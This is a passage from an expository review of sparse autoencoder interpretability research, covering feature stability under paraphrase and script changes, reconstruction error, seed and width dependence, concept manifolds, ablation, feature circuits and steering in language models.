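Huang and colleagues don't count these cases separately, though how to interpret the zero depends on which is more common. They do note that when k is large, the kth-highest score is often negative. Every feature with a positive score is then in the top k, and other features can't push it out. The ranking explanation is therefore weakest at large k, where sensitivity was lowest.

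They tested the importance of the margin by sorting the selected features into eight equal groups. Four of them are shown here:

| Margin on the original | Share that left the top k | Average rank on the original | Average rank on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 4.47 to 62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

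For example, one passage began "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". After GPT-4o reworded this to describe a musical group that "surpasses language barriers", one feature fell from rank 128 to rank 155.

About half of the selected features left the top k, averaged over the eight groups. But the groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so the count seems to include selected features that were never active because their scores were not positive. The share of active features that left the top k could be lower.

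The margin is also a useful predictor by a second measure, the probability that a feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed. A value of 0.5 would mean that the margin is no help. The probability was 0.73 at layer 8 and between 0.75 and 0.85 at six other layers. The eight groups would imply about 0.90, so the two results probably cover different cases.

The 94.1% also suggests that more is going on than small random changes near the cutoff. If paraphrasing raised margins as often as it lowered them, a feature right at the cutoff would drop out about half the time. Huang and colleagues model the change in margin as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

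P(drop) = Φ((−mᵢ(x) − μ)/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a margin near zero, a drop rate of 94% requires an average fall of about 1.6 standard deviations. Some of this fall is what one would expect from picking out the features that scored highly on one particular wording. A new wording won't usually have the same quirks that helped them into the top k.

Rewording can switch features off even when they don't compete to be active. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, where each feature has its own fixed threshold. Paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the activations closest to their thresholds and 1.5% of those furthest away. In the closest group, the average score fell from 0.10 above the threshold to 0.34 below it. Outranking alone would not explain this result, because the features' own scores had fallen.

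### Training features to keep their place

Huang and colleagues used their diagnosis to add a term to the training loss. For each feature i that is active on the original x, it penalises the autoencoder by

max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where B(x′) is a weighted average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty is zero if the feature beats this average by at least 0.01, so training tries to keep the feature ahead of the competitors that would replace it.

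The method raised rare-feature sensitivity by 12.3 percentage points on the texts used to choose its settings. On 856 other texts with two paraphrases each, sensitivity rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while the squared error barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.888). In other models, sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points (Qwen2.5-1.5B) or fell by 0.8 points (Gemma-2-9B).

A more obvious remedy is to widen the gap between the kth-highest score and the next one on every text. This halved the near ties but quadrupled the squared error and lowered rare-feature sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.428. The paper's own method left the number of near ties unchanged, which suggests that what matters is which features end up above the cutoff.

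It's less clear that the repaired features track meaning better. When related and unrelated passages were compared, activation on a passage's own paraphrases rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but activation on paraphrases of unrelated passages also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement could come from the features activating more readily on any text. Huang and colleagues say that false activations on unrelated text stayed low in a separate check, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

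### Serbian in two scripts

Paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, even when people approve them. Serbian is a cleaner test because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Switching alphabets produces completely different tokens but keeps the language, words and meaning the same.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked. He recorded which features of a JumpReLU autoencoder were active at the last token of each sentence. To compare two sets of active features, he divided the number of features they shared by the number in at least one set. The last column below converts his averages into numbers of shared features, assuming 22 active features per sentence,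 about the average he found at one middle layer.

| What differs between the sentences | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Script (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

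Changing the script replaced every Serbian token but switched off only about three of 22 features, while a paraphrase that stayed in English switched off about five. Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study of 30 sentences, used a different set of autoencoders and also found that changing the script affected fewer features than paraphrasing. The overlap between the features active in each script rose with model size, from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion.

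These results are about whole active sets, and individual features can be less reliable. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and that had a label describing content, such as "political leaders". At layer 53, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The comparison with English is somewhat unfair because he chose features that were active on the English originals, but the comparison between the Serbian scripts avoids this problem because he used neither script to choose the features.

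A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when the sentence was written in English, Russian or Serbian in Latin script, but not when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that are rarer in the model's training data. This fits the order of the results, though he infers what the training data contains from general statistics about the web. He notes that a related feature may have been active instead, in which case the code would still contain some of the information that seems to be missing.

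Other work found a much stronger effect of script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) converted text from other scripts into Latin letters and compared the features associated with each language before and after. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was low. But the test covered only features associated with a particular language, which may be especially likely to depend on its script. Romanised text is also unusual in many languages, whereas people write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic.

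### Features that are supposed to track wording

A language model has to predict the exact next word, so it needs to represent wording as well as meaning. Some features should therefore switch off when the wording changes. In one of Huang and colleagues' pairs, "favorite color" became "most cherished color", and a feature dropped from rank 128 to rank 205. If that feature tracks the word "favorite", it should be zero on the paraphrase. Huang and colleagues accept that some rare features may track wording in this way.

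Many features could switch off when the wording changes. Even among features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, Karne discarded a third because their labels did not describe content alone. Most of the discarded labels described surface form, such as formatting or particular tokens. Rare features may also be more likely than common ones to track specific words, which could explain part of the difference in sensitivity between rare and common features.

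The objection applies less to Tian and colleagues' test, because their new texts were supposed to preserve any wording that the examples shared. The new texts for a "favorite" feature, for instance, should have contained "favorite". A feature's failure to activate on these texts is therefore harder to dismiss, unless the feature tracks something that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the human raters noticed.

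It also doesn't explain why a feature that really represents political leaders would be active in one Serbian script and not the other. But the feature's label may be wrong. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and judged that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason its label didn't mention, so its inactivity on the Serbian version was not a failure to detect the labelled concept.

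One way to tell these cases apart is to change the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible. If "my favorite color" becomes "my least favorite color", a feature for the word "favorite" should stay active, but a feature for liking something should not. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed meanings in a controlled way and found that how much the active set changed did not match how much people thought the concepts had changed. A small change in the active set therefore does not reliably show that the meaning is nearly the same, and a large one can result from a harmless paraphrase.

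For someone monitoring a model, it may not matter much whether a feature switched off by mistake or because it tracks wording. If a feature labelled "threats" tracks the word "kill", it correctly stays off when a threat avoids that word, but someone relying on the label would still miss the threat.

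## What the active set reconstructs and what it leaves out

Researchers can test features one at a time using labels or paraphrases. They can also assess the whole active set, without labelling any features, by measuring how accurately it reconstructs the activation vector.

### Measures of reconstruction

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² depends on the scale of the activation vectors, so it can't be compared between layers or models. Dividing it by the variance of the vectors removes this problem:

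explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²)/(average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that returned μ for every input would score 0.

Neither measure shows whether the network could work with the reconstruction. To find out, researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and record the next-token loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct next token a lower probability. They often report the result as

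loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_x̂)/(L_ablated − L_x)

where L_x is the normal loss, L_x̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is the loss when x is replaced with something uninformative, such as zeros or the mean vector. Suppose these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0. The loss recovered is then 4.8/5.0, or 96%. That sounds nearly perfect, but a rise of 0.2 means that the network typically gives the correct token a probability 18% lower than before.

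The choice of replacement also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small. Three of them are shown here:

| Features | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered (against zeros) | Loss recovered (against the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
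| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Scores measured against a zero baseline are higher because replacing activations with zeros harms the network more than replacing them with their mean. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, but with diminishing returns. The last eightfold increase in width lowered the squared error by only 22%.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active features per token, which left up to 35% outside the reconstruction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports 83% to 90% for GPT-2, with 29 to 93 active features out of 16,384. GPT-2's activations are much easier to reconstruct, so the higher figures don't show that autoencoders have improved by that much. On Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoders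 that Bussmann and colleagues compared in 2025 explained only 70% to 72% with 40 active features.

A sparse autoencoder can have high explained variance and still miss a rare concept completely. Suppose activation vectors have a total variance of 100, and a concept adds a component of length 3 to 1% of them. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the average squared error rises by 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, so an explained variance of 90% falls only to 89.91%.

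Better reconstruction can go with a less accurate active set. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) compared standard autoencoders with their own design, Spatial-SAE, which takes neighbouring patches into account. They used artificial image data with 16,384 known concepts on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. For both TopK and BatchTopK, Spatial-SAE had more accurate active sets but worse reconstructions in all 300 comparisons. With ReLU, its active sets were better in 85% of comparisons, and its reconstructions were always worse. With JumpReLU, it was better on both measures every time. Choosing by explained variance would therefore have selected the less accurate active set in most of these comparisons.

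### The part that no active feature carries

When a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, its reconstruction error can be higher on tokens where that concept is present. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 features. The most similar directions in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error averaged 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rose on these tokens, but only half as much. The activation vector evidently represented the phrase, even though the smaller dictionary had no feature for it.

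*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector x − x̂ using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map fitted to predict the error from x explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on new tokens, depending on the autoencoder. A weighted sum of the entries of x also predicted the error's squared length, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

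Missing concepts would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose p and q are perpendicular directions, x = 2p + 3q, and the dictionary contains only p. The error is 3q, and a linear map that keeps only the q component of x predicts it exactly. Coefficients that are too small would also make the error predictable, since part of it would point along x. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so small coefficients can't be the whole explanation.

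The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that wider dictionaries learn some of the missing concepts. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied as width increased at a fixed L0, and decreased somewhat in other layers. If the trend in the middle layers continues, even a very wide dictionary would leave part of the vector unexplained.

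A better encoder would not remove much of the nonlinear error either. Engels and colleagues kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search related to matching pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. They also trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and automated descriptions of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These gaps are small, but both suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that an autoencoder could learn as single directions.

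When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, both the predictable part and the nonlinear part reduced the extra next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size. The network therefore uses some information in the nonlinear error, which neither the active set nor the predictable error captures.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary is a poor check on the tokens where a smaller one fails. Because the length of the error is predictable, a monitor could estimate how much of each vector the active set omits and rely less on zeros when the estimate is high, though this would not show which concept is missing.

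### Training again with another seed

If activation vectors had one correct decomposition and training always found it, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two TopK autoencoders one to one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

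Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same model layer with different random seeds. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared only 42% of them when trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, and those with about 131,000 features shared only 30% when trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

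Many of the unshared features were hard to describe, but some were not. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 in a detection test where guessing would give 0.5, yet its partner in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. The second autoencoder's active set could therefore lack this feature even on a citation full of such abbreviations.

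Gerasimov and colleagues made a finer measurement of the same thing by training 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure may be higher than the earlier one partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test ignored the encoder rows. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

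The unstable features matter less for reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still reduced explained variance and increased next-token loss far more. Unstable features also tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

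Reconstruction and reproducibility can conflict, as these results for different autoencoders on the same layer show:

| Rule | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, the one with the best reconstruction has the least reproducible features. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

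Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same part of the space. Their example has 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which have directions in a single plane. Any vector in the plane can be written as a combination of many different pairs of directions, so training does little to favor the true ones. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 concepts almost every time. Each run also learned the plane but not the individual concepts in it, and features for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

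Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another, even though few matched individually. The evidence is weaker than in the artificial case because the subspace occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, which makes it less clear what the subspace represents.

### Wider dictionaries and smaller parts

Changing the width of the dictionary alters the features even more systematically. In a wider dictionary, Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. After a split like this, base64 may be present even when the "digits" feature is inactive, because one of the other two may be active instead.

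Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish such splits from new discoveries. They copied features one at a time from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and measured the squared error. A feature that lowered the error supplied something the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the narrower dictionary already represented that part of the vector, so the combined reconstruction counted it twice. Features with no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary usually lowered the error. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were new.

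Some of the other features resembled several features of the narrower dictionary at once, which suggests that wider dictionaries combine concepts as well as splitting them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active per shape. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-feature dictionary, even if colour and shape vary independently.

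To check whether features in a real dictionary combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. It split the direction of an Albert Einstein feature into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of a 3,072-feature dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

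An active Einstein feature can therefore add a "scientist" component to the reconstruction while the dictionary's own "scientist" feature, if it has one, is at zero. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature is not just the sum of these parts. The decomposition also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds the feature from them.

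Two active sets can have no feature in common and still produce the same vector. If the "blue" and "square" vectors sum exactly to the "blue square" vector, a probe for "blue" gives the same output on both reconstructions, even though only one active set contains the "blue" feature.

Similar scores do not guarantee that two reconstructions agree this well. If two autoencoders each explain 89% of the variance, the mean squared difference between their reconstructions could be 22% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, and up to 44% if the errors are opposite. Some differences between active sets may therefore be differences in what they reconstruct.

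### Circles, curves and regions

Some concepts are not represented by a single direction. For example, the days of the week form a cycle, and a network can represent them as points around a circle. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features together reconstructed the names of weekdays in this way.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points on a circle, an example of a manifold (here, a curve or surface whose points represent the possible values of a concept). With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature was active on its own arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. This is possible because a ReLU feature in a plane is active on one side of a straight line, which can cut off an arc of the circle.

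Narrower arcs reduce the sparsity penalty. If feature directions are evenly spaced, an exact code for a point between two of them uses both neighbours. At the midpoint, the coefficients sum to 1/cos(Δ/2), where Δ is the angle between the neighbours:

| Features | Angle between neighbours | Sum of coefficients at the midpoint | Share of the circle where each is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 | 50% |
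| 8 | 45° | 1.08 | 25% |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 8% |

These figures describe an ideal code, which a trained encoder only approximates. They show why an autoencoder may keep adding features for a circle that it could already reconstruct with four features.

When features tile a circle of weekdays, a feature near Tuesday is inactive on Friday, although the concept "day of the week" is present in both cases. A zero means either that the point is elsewhere on the circle or that the text isn't about weekdays, and telling these cases apart requires looking at the other features in the group. Someone who labelled each feature separately might never notice the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this tiling a local representation of the manifold. In a global representation, a small group of features spans the whole space containing the manifold, as four features can span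 a plane. The coefficients then matter more, because the same two features can be active across a quarter of the circle. The paper recommends looking for groups of features instead of isolated directions.

Tiling a manifold could use up most of the features in a dictionary. In the model that Michaud and colleagues analyse, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n features tile it. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts an autoencoder with N features learns grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many features would learn only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned just 3 million concepts.

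It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance of the points from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped at about two features per dimension, probably because a feature's boundary is flat. With an encoder row of length 1 and a bias of −0.9, a feature is active within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5, so it can't mark out one fixed range of angles. Real concepts usually vary in strength, so this result is some reason for optimism. They also found few pairs of nearly identical directions in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, whereas dense tiling would produce many. In the one dictionary where they examined such pairs, one member of each pair was dead.

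In images, a concept can be spread over several features even when no curve is involved. Mencattini and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision model, and found holes in the features for grass, ceilings and staircases. One patch of a lawn would activate the grass feature, while the next would activate a different one. The standard loss treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches of an image would not change it. Training therefore does not favor a feature that covers the whole lawn.

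With TopK, the best single feature for an object class averaged 57.5% of the F1 of a linear probe trained on labels. Spatial-SAE raised this to 65.4%. With all four selection rules, a language model also rated Spatial-SAE's features higher for the quality of their activation maps (the patches where each feature is active) and for their consistency across images. Spatial-SAE's reconstructions were worse, mostly in fine spatial detail, where explained variance was up to 0.37 lower. The trade-off may be worthwhile for large areas such as lawns and ceilings, but a design that favours agreement between neighbouring patches could miss objects that cover only one patch.

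### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

The case for this view is strongest for active features. If a feature is active only on percent signs, its activity is good evidence of a percent sign, whether or not another run would learn the same feature. Reproducibility also gives some evidence that is not available from automated descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Much of what recurs in the trained network is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the text or the method.

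Inferring what a network represents from its autoencoder features is least reliable when those features are inactive. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a network's features and then check, for example, that it never lies. This requires a complete list, but a single autoencoder misses nameable features that another one finds, as well as whatever remains in the reconstruction error. If an auditor sees no active feature for deception, that result applies to one training run, and a different seed or width might have produced such a feature. Using several autoencoders would help with features that depend on the seed, but not with concepts that all of them miss.

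One response is to keep only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, initialized a new autoencoder with the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as a standard autoencoder. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly retrained an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, each time keeping the features that contributed most to next-token predictions, and ended with a core of 197 features. This is weaker evidence of reproducibility because they copied the selected features' encoder rows into each new run and froze them.

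A feature that appears in every training run can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the training loss with any random seed, so a feature for words that start with S could appear in every run and be inactive on "short" each time.

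## What changes when a feature is switched off or on

A feature can track a concept reliably even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network's output depends on a feature, researchers change the feature's coefficient while the network is running and compare the output with and without the change.

### Editing a feature without losing the error

Let h be the activation vector (x in the earlier formulas), z its code, and D the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The reconstruction is then b + Dz, and the error is e = h − (b + Dz). If we change the code from z to z′ and add the old error back to the new reconstruction, we get

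h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The vector moves only along the directions of the features whose coefficients changed. If z′ equals z, it doesn't move at all.

The alternative is to pass the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, to the later layers. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, this also removes the error e, so the measured effect combines the edit with the loss of e. The error can be large. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

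The two-dimensional example from the first section shows the difference. There h was (3, 2), the reconstruction was (3.1, 1.8) and feature 3 contributed (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the rest of the network subtracts the second number from the first, and we want to know what feature 3 does to the result.

| Vector passed to the later layers | Value | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2) | 1.0 | none |
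| Feature 3 off, error kept | (2.4, 1.2) | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Feature 3 off, error dropped | (2.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Nothing switched off, error dropped | (3.1, 1.8) | 1.3 | +0.3 |

Switching off feature 3 changes the output by 0.2. Someone who also dropped the error would measure a change of 0.5 and might attribute all of it to the feature. In this example the two effects add up, so we could subtract the 0.3 that comes from dropping the error. The later layers of a real network are not linear, so subtraction may not work there.

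Even if the error is kept, an edit may create a vector that the network could never produce itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that large coefficients, or combinations of features that don't normally occur together, can create vectors unlike any natural one. The output may then mainly show how the network responds to an unusual input.

### Switching a feature off

Zero ablation sets one coefficient to zero, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution from the activation vector:

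h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that each respond to one word and its variants. They removed each feature only at positions where it was active, and recorded the logit of its word (the score the model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities). In 178 of 208 combinations of autoencoder and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed random features with similar coefficients.

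The chosen features had decoder directions that resembled the word's own input vector, and this resemblance alone might have produced the result. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases when the controls had a similar resemblance, so an active feature of this simple kind usually contributes something to the output.

A feature often contributes little to a word's logit. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A fall of 0.26 reduces the odds of the word by about 23%.

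Ablating an inactive feature can't change the output, because zᵢ is already zero and h′ equals h. The unchanged output therefore isn't evidence that the feature is unimportant. For example, if on "short" another feature has absorbed the role of the feature for words that start with S, ablating the inactive feature would leave the output unchanged, whatever the network does with information about first letters.

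A network's output can also depend on a feature being inactive. A network might continue "The keys" with "are" partly because its feature for singular nouns is inactive. Zero ablation can't detect this because the feature is already zero, so only switching it on would be informative.

### Comparing two inputs

Samuel Marks and colleagues developed a method that can detect it, called sparse feature circuits, and tested it on grammatical agreement. A circuit is a small part of the network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The method compares an original input with an altered one that calls for a different answer, such as "The keys" and "The key". It then estimates how the original answer would be affected if one feature took the coefficient it has on the altered input:

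estimated effect = (coefficient on the altered input − coefficient on the original) × slope

The slope is how fast the log-probability of the original answer changes as the feature's coefficient rises. Measuring each feature's effect exactly would take a separate run of the network for every feature, but a few runs give the slopes for all of them. The slope may change from one coefficient to the other, so Li and Subramani average it over several points between the two inputs.

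Suppose the answer is "are" and two features have these made-up values:

| Feature | On "The keys" | On "The key" | Slope | Estimated effect on "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 4 | 0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Singular noun | 0 | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The singular feature is inactive on the original input, but it still gets a score. The score is negative because activating the feature would make "are" less likely, so the feature's inactivity supports the answer.

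A feature gets a score of zero if its coefficient is the same on both inputs, so every feature that is inactive on both scores zero. In Li and Subramani's experiments, only about 11,000 to 31,000 of the 425,984 features across Gemma-2-2B's layers had a nonzero score on a given example. The rest may still matter for the task. If both inputs were about cooking, comparing them couldn't show whether the absence of a chemistry feature made any difference.

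Li and Subramani re-examined the method in 2026 on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They kept the error fixed at its value on the original input. For each task, they listed the highest-scoring 10% of scored features on each of 1,000 examples, then defined the task's circuit as the features that appeared in at least half of the lists. The circuits had 226 features on average.

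On average, only 17% of the features on an example's list belonged to the task's circuit. The share ranged from 41% for addition to between 2% and 5% for logic and science questions. In the task with two names, switching off the 256 shared features left the model's accuracy at 100%. Switching off the features on each example's own list lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. A feature can therefore be essential on one example and inactive on another example of the same task.

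The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on three other tasks, while switching off another task's circuit removed 26% to 31%. But the test worked by setting coefficients to zero, so it couldn't test features that were already inactive on an input. Replacing coefficients with their average over the altered inputs would have switched some of those features on. Li and Subramani did this only for neurons and larger components, where it barely changed their conclusions.

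### Switching a feature on

Clamping fixes a feature's coefficient at a chosen value α, whatever the encoder computes:

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting an inactive feature's activation to α adds α times its direction. Many researchers instead add a fixed multiple of the direction without first removing the feature's current contribution. Both methods are forms of steering.

The best-known example of steering a model with a feature is Golden Gate Claude, from 2024, in which Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues reported that their features both respond to abstract behaviours and cause them. But the features they showcased were easy cases, so the results don't show how often steering works on a typical feature.

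In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if read directly as the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much the probability of a listed token rises when the feature is switched on very strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

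Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01, so even very strong steering raised the probability of the best listed token by at most about one percentage point.

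One layer-8 feature was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Strong steering with it made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text, rather than write "primary" itself. A layer-22 feature whose direction promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

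Arad and colleagues count the first feature as a failure for steering, and it is one if the aim is to produce the word. But the result is more favourable to the label. If an active feature means that the last word was "primary", switching the feature on should make "school" more likely. A label based on inputs implies that the model will continue as if the concept were present, which need not involve mentioning it.

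Choosing features by output score makes steering more effective. On the benchmark AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. In AxBench's original results, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues passed the edited reconstruction to the later layers without adding back the reconstruction error, which may have lowered their scores somewhat.

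Features that respond to an input can also have the expected effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited the images given to a driving model in ways that should make the car stop, then increased the features that had responded most. Increasing them tended to change the braking as expected. Unlike those in Arad and colleagues' sample, these features were selected for their response to a cue directly relevant to the output.

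Even when steering works, the steered feature may not be the only cause of the effect. If two decoder directions have a dot product of 0.8, adding 5 times the first raises the vector's component along the second by 4. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many similar neighbours need less steering to produce a behaviour when those neighbours also promote it, while isolated features need more.

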